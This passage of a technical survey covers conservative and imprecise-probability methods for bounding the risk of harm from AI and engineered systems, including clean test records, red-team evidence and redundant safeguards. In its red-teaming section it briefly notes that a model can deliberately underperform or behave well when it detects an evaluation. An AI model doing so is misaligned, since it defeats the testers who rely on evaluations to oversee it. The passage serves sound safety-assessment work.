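The worst case has t at 1, so that all the imaginary trials caused harm. The probability that the next run is harmless is then n/(n + s). If it is harmless, the record is one run longer, and the probability for the run after that is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + s). The probability that all of the next n runs are harmless is the product of n such fractions. For s = 1, it is

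n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × … × (2n − 1)/(2n) = n/(2n) = 1/2

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. For s = 2, each denominator cancels the numerator two places later, which leaves

n(n + 1) / [2n(2n + 1)]

For large n this is about 1/4, so the upper probability of at least one harm in the next million runs is about 3/4 when s = 2, and 1/2 when s = 1. More generally, for m future runs it is about 1 − (n/(n + m))^s. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula for an ordinary beta prior.

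The upper probability of harm depends on how long the clean record is relative to the planned use, so a thousand clean runs support the next thousand as well as a million support the next million. To keep the upper probability of any harm below 1%, the clean record has to be about 200 times as long as the planned use with s = 2, and 99 times as long with s = 1. A widely used AI system can do more runs in a day than its developers did in testing, so a clean test record by itself will rarely be long enough to meet such a limit.

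Imprecision only partly explains the 75% figure. A uniform prior is precise, yet it gives a probability of about 50% for at least one harm in the second million runs. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 29%. The agency should not treat the runs as independent, each with a two-in-a-million chance of harm. That would give 86% instead of 75%, because it leaves out what the agency would learn from each further harmless run.

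### Choosing s and trusting the record

Walley's model leaves the choice of s to the analyst. Without a limit on s, the upper probability would stay at 1 however long the clean record was. One way to choose s is to decide how much the first observation should narrow the interval. The width is 1 at the start and s/(1 + s) after one trial, so s = 1 halves it, while s = 2 reduces it only to 2/3. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) applies the halving rule to a comparison of two samples and obtains an s of about 0.41, so the same rule can require different values of s in different problems.

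A small s can also make the upper probability too low, because it lets the data overwhelm a prior judgement that deserved more weight. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that when analysts can put limits on t, a model with s = 2 learns too fast if there have been no failures. Suppose experts believe that a backup pump fails on at most 1% of demands, so that t is at most 0.01. After 100 demands without a failure, the upper probability with s = 2 is 0.02/102, or about 0.0002, which is about a fiftieth of the experts' figure. But a pump that fails on 1% of demands has about a 37% chance of completing 100 demands without a failure. With s = 100, the upper probability falls only to 0.005. The paper recommends giving a range for s as well as for t when there is prior information.

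The model also treats the trials as exchangeable, meaning that the number of harms matters but their order does not. In practice this requires future runs to resemble past ones. A system update, new users or an attacker who has found a weakness can break this assumption. The records must also be accurate. Using an extended version of the model, Trojani of the University of St. Gallen found that if observers have any chance of misrecording outcomes, the predictions stay vacuous no matter how many trials they record.

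When an assessor doubts exchangeability, a long clean record can reduce confidence in the system. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied an assessor who is not certain that outcomes are independent, using a model in which each outcome can depend on the one before. They looked for the lowest confidence in the software consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As clean trials accumulated, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long clean run may show only that easy conditions tend to persist, as when a car meets only quiet roads, and the software might still fail often elsewhere. The record remained useful for longer when the assessor was more confident in independence.

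### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most assessors know too little to specify a full prior, but Walley's model uses almost none of what they do know. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the worst prior that satisfies them. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood, Povyakalo and Wright published an early version in 2011, and Strigini, Zhao and others later extended it. The early applications were systems such as nuclear protection software, where any failure is serious and the test record normally contains no failures.

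Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many fatality-free miles would justify 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. They supposed that the car's makers aimed for a rate a hundred times lower and that, before road testing, an assessor was 90% sure the makers had succeeded. The assessor also believed that the rate could not be below 10^-15 per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail.

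Let g be the makers' goal, b the human rate, and θ the prior confidence that the goal has been met. Many priors fit these beliefs. For a clean record, the worst one puts the whole of θ exactly at g, because that is the acceptable rate least likely to produce such a record. It puts the rest just above b, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce one. After n clean miles, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of

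θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, which takes about 69 million miles. If θ is only 0.1, it takes 476 million. A widely cited RAND Corporation study arrived at 275 million with classical statistics, which use no prior. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of confidence differ in meaning. RAND's figure means that a car worse than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record.

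A conservative method can therefore require less testing than an ordinary one if the prior confidence is high. But the 90% needs evidence behind it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest getting this from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. High prior confidence would be harder to justify for a system without such a backup.

Fatalities change the comparison sharply. To support a claim that a car is 20% better than human drivers after 43 fatalities, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for RAND's method and about 6.4 billion for a uniform prior. No number of fatality-free miles can support a claim that the car is better than the goal g, because the assessor never distinguished between a car that just meets the goal and one that beats it.

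Zhao and colleagues also considered a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is moving to another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the car's fatality rate will be no worse there, the car needs 19 million clean miles in the second city to support the same claim. If the assessor is 80% sure, the car needs 170 million. The same calculation applies to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the first and second cities. Past some point, more clean miles in the first city weaken the case for safety in the second, because they favour the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the first and unsafe in the second.

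The worst prior depends on the question, so an agency cannot use one "pessimistic prior" for everything. A prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound does not generally give the highest expected fatality rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using it for the wrong question produces optimistic answers.

An upper probability of harm should bound the chance that the system causes harm in its next m uses. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved this problem for assessors who divide the possible failure rates into ranges and give a probability to each. In the example above of a million clean runs, if an assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the harm rate is at most one in a hundred million, the worst prior puts the other 10% at a rate of about 0.7 in a million. That rate is low enough to make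 a clean first million runs fairly likely, but high enough to make harm in the second million a serious risk. The upper probability of at least one harm in the second million is about 3.6%, compared with 75% in Walley's model. If the assessor was only 50% sure, it is about 18%.

Most of that improvement comes from the assessor's belief. Before any testing, the 90% belief gave an upper probability of about 11% for a million runs, and the clean record reduced it by a factor of three. Even an endless clean record could not bring the upper probability below about 1%, because the system's harm rate might be exactly one in a hundred million.

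### Uses on AI systems

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used sets of beta priors to assess four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on programming and reading-comprehension benchmarks. Their method uses evidence from one kind of programming task to inform estimates for another, and weights the tasks by how often users are expected to need them. It produces a range of posterior distributions for the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. The models failed about half of the programming tasks, so the prior mattered much less than it would for a harm nobody has seen. The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, and the paper excludes agents that carry memory between tasks, as many systems capable of serious damage now do.

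Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper concerns a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and its log may record only that it made an error. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error does not necessarily reach a more cautious conclusion. If the monitor has made no errors, the conclusion is the same either way. Salako and Muhammad found that after one error, an assessor who ignored its type could regain 95% confidence with further error-free operation, while one who knew the type might never regain it.

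This happens because the assessor had set a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type of error. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor might never miss a danger. Under the worst prior, a single miss then proves that the monitor is not good, and no later success can change that. If the assessor also believes that each type of error has some tiny minimum rate, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one case it took about 10^13 further clean decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the type was ignored. For a log without error types, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest.

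Red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI model misbehave, produces clean records too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean record should shift belief between two possible harm rates. After a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall to 0.77 times their previous value. Someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 43% chance. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds between two rates in the same two-to-one ratio only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

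Kaur argues that more skilful testing can do what longer testing can't. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark for a harm with a rate of one in a thousand would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model gives no evidence, however high its success rate.

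The two success rates in this argument are illustrative, and nobody knows them for a catastrophic harm. A credal set could allow for this by including a range of values for each. If the ranges overlap, some member of the set gives the attack the same chance of success against both kinds of model, and a failed attempt leaves the upper probability that the model is dangerous at least as high as before. The two rates would actually be equal if a dangerous model recognised tests and behaved well during them. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation, so testers who want to count a failed attack as evidence of safety need grounds for believing it would have worked on a model that was hiding dangerous behaviour.

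## Sets of distributions that the data cannot rule out

Every method in the previous section starts from something the assessor believes before seeing the data. Many statisticians and engineers would rather start with all possible distributions and discard the ones that fit the data too badly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field that relies most on such sets. Researchers there call a credal set an ambiguity set, and they look for the decision whose highest expected loss over the set is lowest. If the loss is 1 when a harm happens and 0 otherwise, the highest expected loss is the upper probability of that harm.

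### What the confidence level covers

Suppose an agency has a method for building an ambiguity set from N independent observations, and the method produces a set containing the true distribution p* at least 95% of the time. The worst-case bound on harm over that set holds whenever the set contains p*, so it also holds at least 95% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues state this as a theorem.

The recipe requires no prior, and the 95% is how often it works. When it fails, the upper probability doesn't limit the chance of harm. If the agency permits an action whenever the upper probability is at most c, harm could follow in up to c + 5% of its decisions. A bound of one in a million at 95% confidence therefore only guarantees an overall risk of at most about 5%. An overall risk near one in a million requires a recipe that fails on only about one data set in a million.

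The theorem's main attraction is that it covers every action at once. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions whose results all depend on the same uncertain conditions. If the agency computes a separate 95% bound for each, about 50 of the bounds may be wrong. If it then picks the action that looks safest, it will tend to pick one whose risk the data understate, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. With a single ambiguity set, all 1,000 bounds hold whenever the set contains p*, so the 95% confidence level also applies to an action the agency chooses after seeing the bounds.

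### Fixed mean and variance

The three most common kinds of ambiguity set are moment sets, divergence balls and Wasserstein balls. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still builds on them to combine several sources of data.

A moment set contains every distribution with certain averages, usually a given mean and variance. Herbert Scarf used one in 1958 to work out how many newspapers a vendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set is convex because all its members have the same mean and the same mean square, and so does any mixture of them. (Fixing the variance alone would not be enough. An equal mixture of two distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2 has variance 2.)

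Imagine a delivery robot that has to stop before a kerb. Its stopping point varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and on average it stops k standard deviations short of the kerb. If reaching the kerb counts as harm, Cantelli's inequality gives

upper(harm) = 1/(1 + k²)

To see why, let X be the distance by which the robot overshoots its average stopping point, in standard deviations. The quantity (X + 1/k)² is never negative, and it is at least (k + 1/k)² whenever the robot reaches the kerb. Its average is 1 + 1/k², so the probability of harm is at most (1 + 1/k²)/(k + 1/k)², which simplifies to 1/(1 + k²). The probability of harm equals this limit when the robot stops exactly at the kerb with probability 1/(1 + k²) and otherwise stops 1/k standard deviations short of its average stopping point.

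With an average margin of 0.5 m, or five standard deviations, the upper probability is 1/26, or about 3.8%. If the stopping points followed a normal distribution, the probability would be about 3 in 10 million. The robot would need a margin of about 1,000 standard deviations, or 100 m, to bring the upper probability down to one in a million. Under a normal distribution, 4.75 standard deviations, or less than half a metre, would be enough.

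Almost all of that difference comes from assuming a normal shape, and a sample of ordinary runs gives little evidence about the shape that far from the average. More data would not remove the difference either, since Kuhn and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of the mean and variance leaves many distributions in the set. In practice, the agency would also have to estimate the mean and variance. A version by Delage and Ye lets both vary within limits, which the agency can widen to reach any confidence level.

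### Divergence balls

The other two kinds of set are balls, which contain all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution. The reference is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observations a probability of 1/N. Unlike a moment set, a ball can shrink towards the true distribution as data accumulate.

A φ-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from the reference P̂, which for a finite list of outcomes z is

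KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(z) · log[P(z)/P̂(z)]

The divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its components' divergences. If two distributions are within the radius, their mixtures are too, so the ball is convex. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, is also a φ-divergence. In the previous section's table, the class that let no event's probability change by more than 0.01 was a total variation ball.

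The Kullback–Leibler ball has a serious flaw for safety work. If the reference distribution gives an outcome probability 0, every distribution that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away. So if the reference is the empirical distribution and the data contain no harm, the upper probability of harm is 0, however large the radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) describes this as a well-known shortcoming.

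Swapping the two distributions in the formula fixes this problem and gives the likelihood ambiguity set, which contains every distribution that makes the observed data reasonably probable. Suppose a system has completed N independent runs without harm. If the harm rate is q, the probability of this record is (1 − q)^N, which is at least 5% for q up to about 3/N. After a million clean runs, the upper probability of harm on the next run is about three in a million at 95% confidence, close to the two in a million from Walley's model with s = 2.

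For a second million runs, the upper probability of at least one harm is 95%, which is worse than Walley's 75%. This is because the highest rate still in the set gives a 5% chance of another clean million. A lower confidence level doesn't solve the problem, because the bound for an equally long second period always equals the confidence level. To report an upper probability of 10%, the agency would have to use a confidence level of 10%.

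### Wasserstein balls

Unlike divergences, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how close the observations came to harm. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. The work of moving sand is the amount moved times how far it moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

A ball of radius r contains every distribution that one can make from the reference at a transport cost of at most r. The ball is convex because plans can be combined. Suppose one plan turns the reference into P and another turns it into Q, both within this limit. Using the first plan for half of the sand at every point and the second for the other half produces an equal mixture of P and Q, also within the limit. The same works for any other split.

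Suppose that in every test the robot stopped exactly 0.5 m from the kerb, at various points along the road, and that the ball has a radius of 0.005 m. Moving a share w of the probability to the kerb produces a distribution at a distance of 0.5w m from the original. The ball therefore allows w to be at most 0.01, so the upper probability of harm is 1%. If the robot had stopped only 5 cm from the kerb, the upper probability would be 10%. An upper probability of one in a million at 0.5 m would require a radius of half a micrometre.

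The p-Wasserstein distance raises each distance moved to the power p before averaging, then takes the p-th root. The upper probability in the example becomes (0.005/0.5)^p, which is 0.01% for p = 2. In the limit of infinite p, no probability may move more than 5 mm, so the upper probability is 0. Choosing a higher p means assuming that the test data are slightly wrong about many runs rather than badly wrong about a few. However, the distance from the data to the truth never shrinks as p rises, so the set may need a larger radius to include the truth.

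### How large the radius has to be

The standard way to choose a Wasserstein radius uses a theorem by Fournier and Guillin on how quickly the empirical distribution approaches the true one. If each observation consists of d numbers and d is more than 2, the radius needed for a given confidence shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of observations, so halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data. In one dimension, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data.

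In the robot example, shrinking the radius by a factor of 10,000, from 0.005 m to half a micrometre, would take 10^8 times as much data in one dimension, 10^12 times as much in three, and 10^40 times as much in ten. Kuhn and colleagues describe the rate as essentially optimal, so a better proof will not much reduce the data needed to cover the whole distribution.

The theorem also assumes that extreme values are rare, and the radius depends on how rare they are. The agency has to supply that figure. It can hardly be checked with a finite sample, since it concerns events too rare to appear in the sample. This assumption is awkward for a verifier because the harm is likely to be one of those events.

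Practitioners mostly avoid the theoretical radius. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves guarantees for it, but finds it over-conservative in practice and recommends bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. *Distributionally Robust Bootstrap Optimization* (2021) also derives a valid radius, then suggests treating it as a tuning parameter. In cross-validation, the analyst sets aside part of the data, tries several radii on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the part set aside. This is sensible for lowering a warehouse's average costs, but it is a poor way to bound a harm that has never happened. The data set aside contain no harm either, so a radius of zero, with an upper probability of 0, would fit them perfectly.

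A better option is to require only that some member of the set gives the harm at least as high a probability as p* does, even if the set doesn't contain p*, as with the three world models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) reports that the smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster than the radius needed to cover p*. If harm depends only on the robot's distance from the kerb, for example, the agency can reduce each observation to that one number and use the one-dimensional rate. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) gets a similar benefit when parts of the system vary independently, though someone then has to justify the independence.

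*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proposes predicting the radius from features of the data set. The bound is valid at 95% confidence if the predicted radius is at least as large as the true distance in 95% of cases. Nobody can observe the true distance in a real case, so an agency would probably have to check the predictor on simulated problems, which may not resemble the real one.

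Even in one dimension, the Wasserstein bound falls only in proportion to 1/√N, while the bound from counting clean runs falls in proportion to 1/N. Counting therefore gives a tighter bound when the action itself has been tested enough times. The Wasserstein ball is more useful for an action that nobody has tested, as long as the agency can calculate the action's results from conditions it has already measured.

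### Optimal uncertainty quantification

A ball of distributions around the data leaves out much of what engineers know about a machine. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) proposes expressing all of that knowledge as constraints, including physical laws, test results and expert judgement, and then computing the highest probability of failure consistent with them. How the system responds to its inputs may also be uncertain, so each scenario combines a possible response function with a possible distribution of inputs.

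Like a natural extension, the resulting bound is sharp, and *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) concludes that the same information cannot give a better one. An engineer who finds the bound too high needs new information about the machine to lower it.

Owhadi and colleagues tried this on experiments at the California Institute of Technology, where a laboratory fires steel balls 1.8 mm wide at steel plates. A shot failed if the ball did not pierce the plate. The plates were 1.5 to 2.7 mm thick, the ball's speed was 2.1 to 2.8 km/s, and the angle was up to 30° from head-on. The team assumed that these three inputs vary independently and that the mean hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². The bound depended on their other assumptions.

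| Further information | Upper probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The most that each input can change the hole's area, using McDiarmid's inequality (a standard formula) | 66.4% |
| The same information, using the sharp bound | 43.7% |
| A formula for the hole's area | 37.9% |
| The formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula, and an angle of 30° for every shot | 28.0% |
| The formula, and a uniform distribution of all three inputs | 3.8% |

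The 37.9% comes from the worst distribution that the team's computer search found. In it, every shot is head-on at 2.289 km/s, the speed at which the thickest plate just stops the ball. At that speed, the thinnest plate gets a hole of about 8.86 mm². For the average hole to be at least 5.5 mm², at least 62.1% of the plates must be this thin, so at most 37.9% can stop the ball.

The engineers can also use the worst case to decide what to work on. It contains no steep angles, so ruling them out would not lower the bound, but controlling plate thickness should. Knowing that every shot comes at 30° also lowers the bound, because it rules out the head-on shots in the worst case.

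Owhadi and colleagues attribute the gap between 28.0% and 3.8% to missing information, since each bound is the best possible under its assumptions. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does little to help an operator whose gun really does fail 3.8% of the time, because with a limit of 5%, only the last row would permit its use. The formula is also a fit to 56 experiments, but the calculations that use it treat it as exact.

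For any limit on the probability of failure, the method certifies the system if the upper probability is within the limit, rejects it if the lower probability exceeds the limit, and otherwise reports that the information is insufficient. In the third case, it can help choose the next experiment. With a limit of 30%, for instance, no unsafe scenario has more than 59.9% of shots faster than 2.45 km/s, so measuring a higher share would certify the gun. With a limit of 10%, the share would have to be above 90%. If a measurement is inconsistent with every scenario in the set, one of the assumptions is false.

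### Learning from several data sets

Statistical learning theory usually assumes that a model's training data and the data it is later used on come from the same distribution. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) instead start from several training sets that come from different distributions, as records from different hospitals might. One of their methods estimates a distribution for each training set, contaminates each estimate as in the previous section, and takes the convex hull of the results as the credal set. They then assume that this set contains the distribution behind a new dataset, and bound the error rate of a classifier fitted to the new data.

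In the simplest case, the classifier comes from a finite list and at least one candidate on the list makes no errors. Classical theory says that with probability 1 − δ, the candidate that best fits n examples has an error rate of at most

[log(number of candidates) + log(1/δ)] / n

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1%. Caprio and colleagues count only the candidates that make errors under at least one extreme member of the credal set. If there are 50 of these, the bound falls to about 0.7%. But the contamination recipe may not lower the bound, because contamination can put some probability on any example, including one that a given candidate gets wrong. Every candidate then makes errors under some extreme member, so all 1,000 are counted.

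Another of their results bounds how much a classifier's error rate can rise when it is fitted to data from one member of the set and used under another. The rise is at most the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between two members. With 1% contamination the diameter is at least 0.01, so this bound, like the contaminated bounds on harm, cannot be below 1%.

Caprio and colleagues leave to future work any guarantee that the credal set contains the true distribution. Their theory therefore lacks the confidence level that is the main reason for building a set from data. (Some newer predictors build their sets from all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one; these come up again with the decision rules.)

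### When deployment differs from the data

A confidence level obtained from sampling applies to the distribution that produced the sample. If the system then operates under a different distribution, the level no longer applies. For Wasserstein balls, the triangle inequality shows what is missing:

distance from data to deployment ≤ distance from data to their source + distance from source to deployment

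More data reduces only the first term on the right. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) accordingly distinguishes a radius that shrinks as the sample grows from a fixed radius, which suits cases where a model is used in a new setting.

Suppose the robot was tested only on dry roads, where it always stopped 0.5 m from the kerb, and that it always slides 0.2 m further on wet roads. A ball that contains the wet-road distribution needs a radius of at least 0.2 m, even with unlimited dry-road data. The upper probability of harm is then 0.2/0.5, or 40%, because a ball large enough to let every run slide 0.2 m further also lets 40% of the runs slide 0.5 m further. Yet on wet roads the robot always stops 0.3 m short of the kerb. The agency could reduce the upper probability to 0 by using the ball with infinite p, which assumes that no run slides more than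 an extra 0.2 m. But if an icy road adds 0.6 m, that assumption is false and the robot will reach the kerb every time.

The dry-road data don't support 0.2 m over 0.6 m. The number has to come from tests on wet and icy roads, from tyre physics, or from someone's judgement, which others need a way to check.

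## Bounds that assume nothing about shape or dependence

Engineers who assess the risk of an accident often have only a few measured facts, such as the smallest and largest load on a beam. They usually choose a full probability distribution for each quantity, assume that the quantities vary independently, and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values thousands of times to see how often the harm occurs. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, object that analysts usually make these assumptions for convenience, without evidence. They would rather use the measurements and leave the rest unspecified. Sander, Bergbäck and Öberg (2006), in *Uncertain Numbers and Uncertainty in the Selection of Input Distributions*, similarly find such precise inputs hard to justify in assessments of contaminated land.

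Members of a mailing list for risk analysts were once asked what A + B is if A is between 2 and 4 and B is between 3 and 5. Half of those who replied gave A and B independent uniform distributions, which makes 7 the most likely sum and puts about 70% of the probability between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half said only that the sum is between 5 and 9. Ferson and Siegrist think the interval is the right answer, because nothing in the question makes 5 a less likely sum than 7. Anyone who trusted the uniform distributions would bet heavily that the sum is above 5.01, but the question gives no grounds for that bet.

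### Probability boxes

A bare interval wastes information when engineers know something about how often different values occur. A probability box, or p-box, keeps it. The cumulative distribution function F(x) of a quantity is the probability that the quantity is at most x. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, define a p-box by a lower curve and an upper curve. It contains every distribution that satisfies

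lower F(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ upper F(x), for every x

A p-box is therefore a credal set, and it is convex because a mixture of two functions that stay between the curves also stays between them. Here is a small p-box for a delivery robot's braking distance.

| Distance x | Lower F(x) | Upper F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 m | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 m | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.998 | 1 |

The probability of exceeding x is 1 − F(x), so the upper probability comes from the lower curve. If the kerb is 0.4 m away when the robot brakes, the upper probability that the robot goes past it is 1 − 0.97, or 3%, and the lower probability is 0. If the kerb is 0.5 m away, the upper probability is 0.2%. The table also shows that the robot's 95th-percentile stopping distance is between 0.3 m and 0.4 m.

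If engineers know that a distribution is normal but know its mean and variance only to within intervals, they can draw the curves along the outer edges of all the normal distributions that fit. If they know the mean and variance but not the shape, they can get the curves from inequalities like Cantelli's, described in the previous section. From a sample of measurements, they can compute Kolmogorov–Smirnov confidence bands, which assume only that the measurements are independent. These bands are wide, extending about 1.36/√n on either side of the observed frequencies at 95% confidence, where n is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, the upper probability of exceeding a limit is at least 13.6%, unless physics or some other knowledge rules out values that high.

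### The Fréchet bounds

The risk from a whole system also depends on how its parts fail together. In 1935 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet showed what follows from the separate probabilities alone. If event A has probability a and event B has probability b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

The proof is short. "A and B" cannot be more probable than A or than B, because it happens only when each of them does. This gives the upper bound for "both". For the lower bound, start from the identity

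P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B)

The left side is at most 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. Like any probability, it is also at least 0. Substituting these two bounds into the identity gives the bounds for "at least one".

The Fréchet bounds are the tightest that the two stated probabilities alone can give. Suppose a number u is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and A happens when u is below a. If B happens when u is below b, the smaller event lies inside the larger one, and "both" has probability min(a, b). If B happens when u is above 1 − b, the events overlap as little as possible, and "both" has probability max(0, a + b − 1). The bounds are therefore the natural extension of the two probabilities.

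In an example from Ferson and Siegrist, two events have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. If the events are independent, the probability that both occur is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the probability that at least one occurs could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

### Two safeguards

Suppose harm occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails with probability at most 10^-3. If they fail independently, the upper probability of harm is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. If nobody knows how their failures are related, it is min(10^-3, 10^-3) = 10^-3, a thousand times higher. The second safeguard then does not lower the bound, because it might fail every time the first does. Two more such safeguards would not lower it either, whereas if all four failed independently, the bound would be 10^-12.

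The independence assumption matters far less when a single failure is enough to cause harm. With ten components that each fail with probability 10^-3, the probability of at least one failure is 0.00996 under independence and at most 0.01 under any form of dependence. An agency short of time should therefore check the assumption first in designs that rely on redundancy.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the independent case to illustrate fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In their example, two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and if the failures are independent, both fail at a rate of at most 1/n². They suggest that this reasoning could apply to a self-driving car that detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, or to a group of AI models that screen inputs for malicious content. Independence is doubtful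 in both cases. Fog can impair cameras and lidar at the same time, models trained on similar data may miss the same inputs, and an attacker will search for an input that gets past every model.

Ferson and Siegrist give the example of backup generators standing side by side, all of which one flood can stop. Operators in New Orleans and Fukushima realised this too late.

### What partial knowledge buys

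Engineers often know something about shared causes of failure. Suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables both, such as a power cut, and that the other failures are independent. The common cause has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, and separate failures coincide with a probability of about 0.00095², or 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, which is about 51 times the figure for full independence but only a twentieth of the bound for unknown dependence. Almost all of this risk comes from the common cause, so making each safeguard less prone to other failures would hardly reduce it.

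| What the agency knows about the two safeguards | Upper probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.000001 |
| 5% of failures have a common cause, and the rest are independent | 0.000051 |
| When the first fails, the second also fails at most 5% of the time | 0.00005 |
| 5% of failures have a common cause, and the rest may be related | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.001 |

The fourth row shows how much the second still depends on independence. Measuring one common cause does not lower the bound if other shared causes may exist. The agency needs a limit on joint failures from all causes, as in the third row. To support that 5% limit at 95% confidence by testing, it would have to see the first safeguard fail about 59 times without the second failing too. At one failure per thousand uses, that takes about 59,000 uses. To directly support a limit of one in a million on joint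 failures, it would need about three million uses without one.

If the agency knows only that the safeguards tend to fail together, the bound stays at 0.001, because this information rules out only the more favourable cases.

### Adding uncertain quantities

The Fréchet bounds also apply to sums and other calculations. Downs and Williamson (1990), in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, developed numerical methods for this, both with and without assuming independence. Ferson and Siegrist illustrate this with two quantities, each uniformly distributed between 1 and 25. Suppose these are the outputs of two pumps, and a flood follows if their total is below 10. If the pumps are independent, the probability of a flood is about 5.6%.

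Even without independence, the total can be below 10 only if at least one pump delivers less than 5. Each pump does so with probability 4/24, so by the bound for "at least one", the probability of a flood is at most 8/24, or one third. The probability can be arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose that whenever the first pump delivers less than 9, the second delivers just too little to bring the total up to 10. The total then falls short about a third of the time, although each pump's output is still uniformly distributed. For other distributions, splitting the 10 into 5 and 5 may not give the lowest bound, so the general method is to try every split.

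Knowing that the two outputs are uncorrelated would narrow the bounds very little. Ferson and Siegrist found that the p-box for the sum of two uncorrelated quantities is almost as wide as the one with no assumption about dependence, because uncorrelated quantities can still be related in many nonlinear ways. Analysts who rerun a simulation with different correlations can therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

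Software can reintroduce the assumption of independence. According to notes hosted by SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, the program pba.r treats separately entered quantities as independent unless the user specifies otherwise. It uses the Fréchet bounds when it cannot determine the dependence.

### Mink on the Housatonic River

An assessment for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared p-boxes with Monte Carlo simulation. It concerned mink exposed to PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along the Housatonic River in New England. Moore explains in *Estimating and Presenting Uncertainties in Empirical Data and Modeling Results* that both methods used the same formula for a mink's daily dose. The dose depends on how much energy the animal needs, what it eats, how contaminated its prey is, and how much time it spends in the area.

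The methods handled missing information differently. From 27 fish samples, the assessors calculated confidence limits of 43.3 and 58.5 mg/kg for the average PCB concentration. They used both limits for the p-box but only the higher one for the simulation. Some prey samples had concentrations too low for the laboratory to detect. Where this made the average uncertain by 30% or more, the simulation used a uniform distribution over the possible averages, and the p-box used only the range of those averages.

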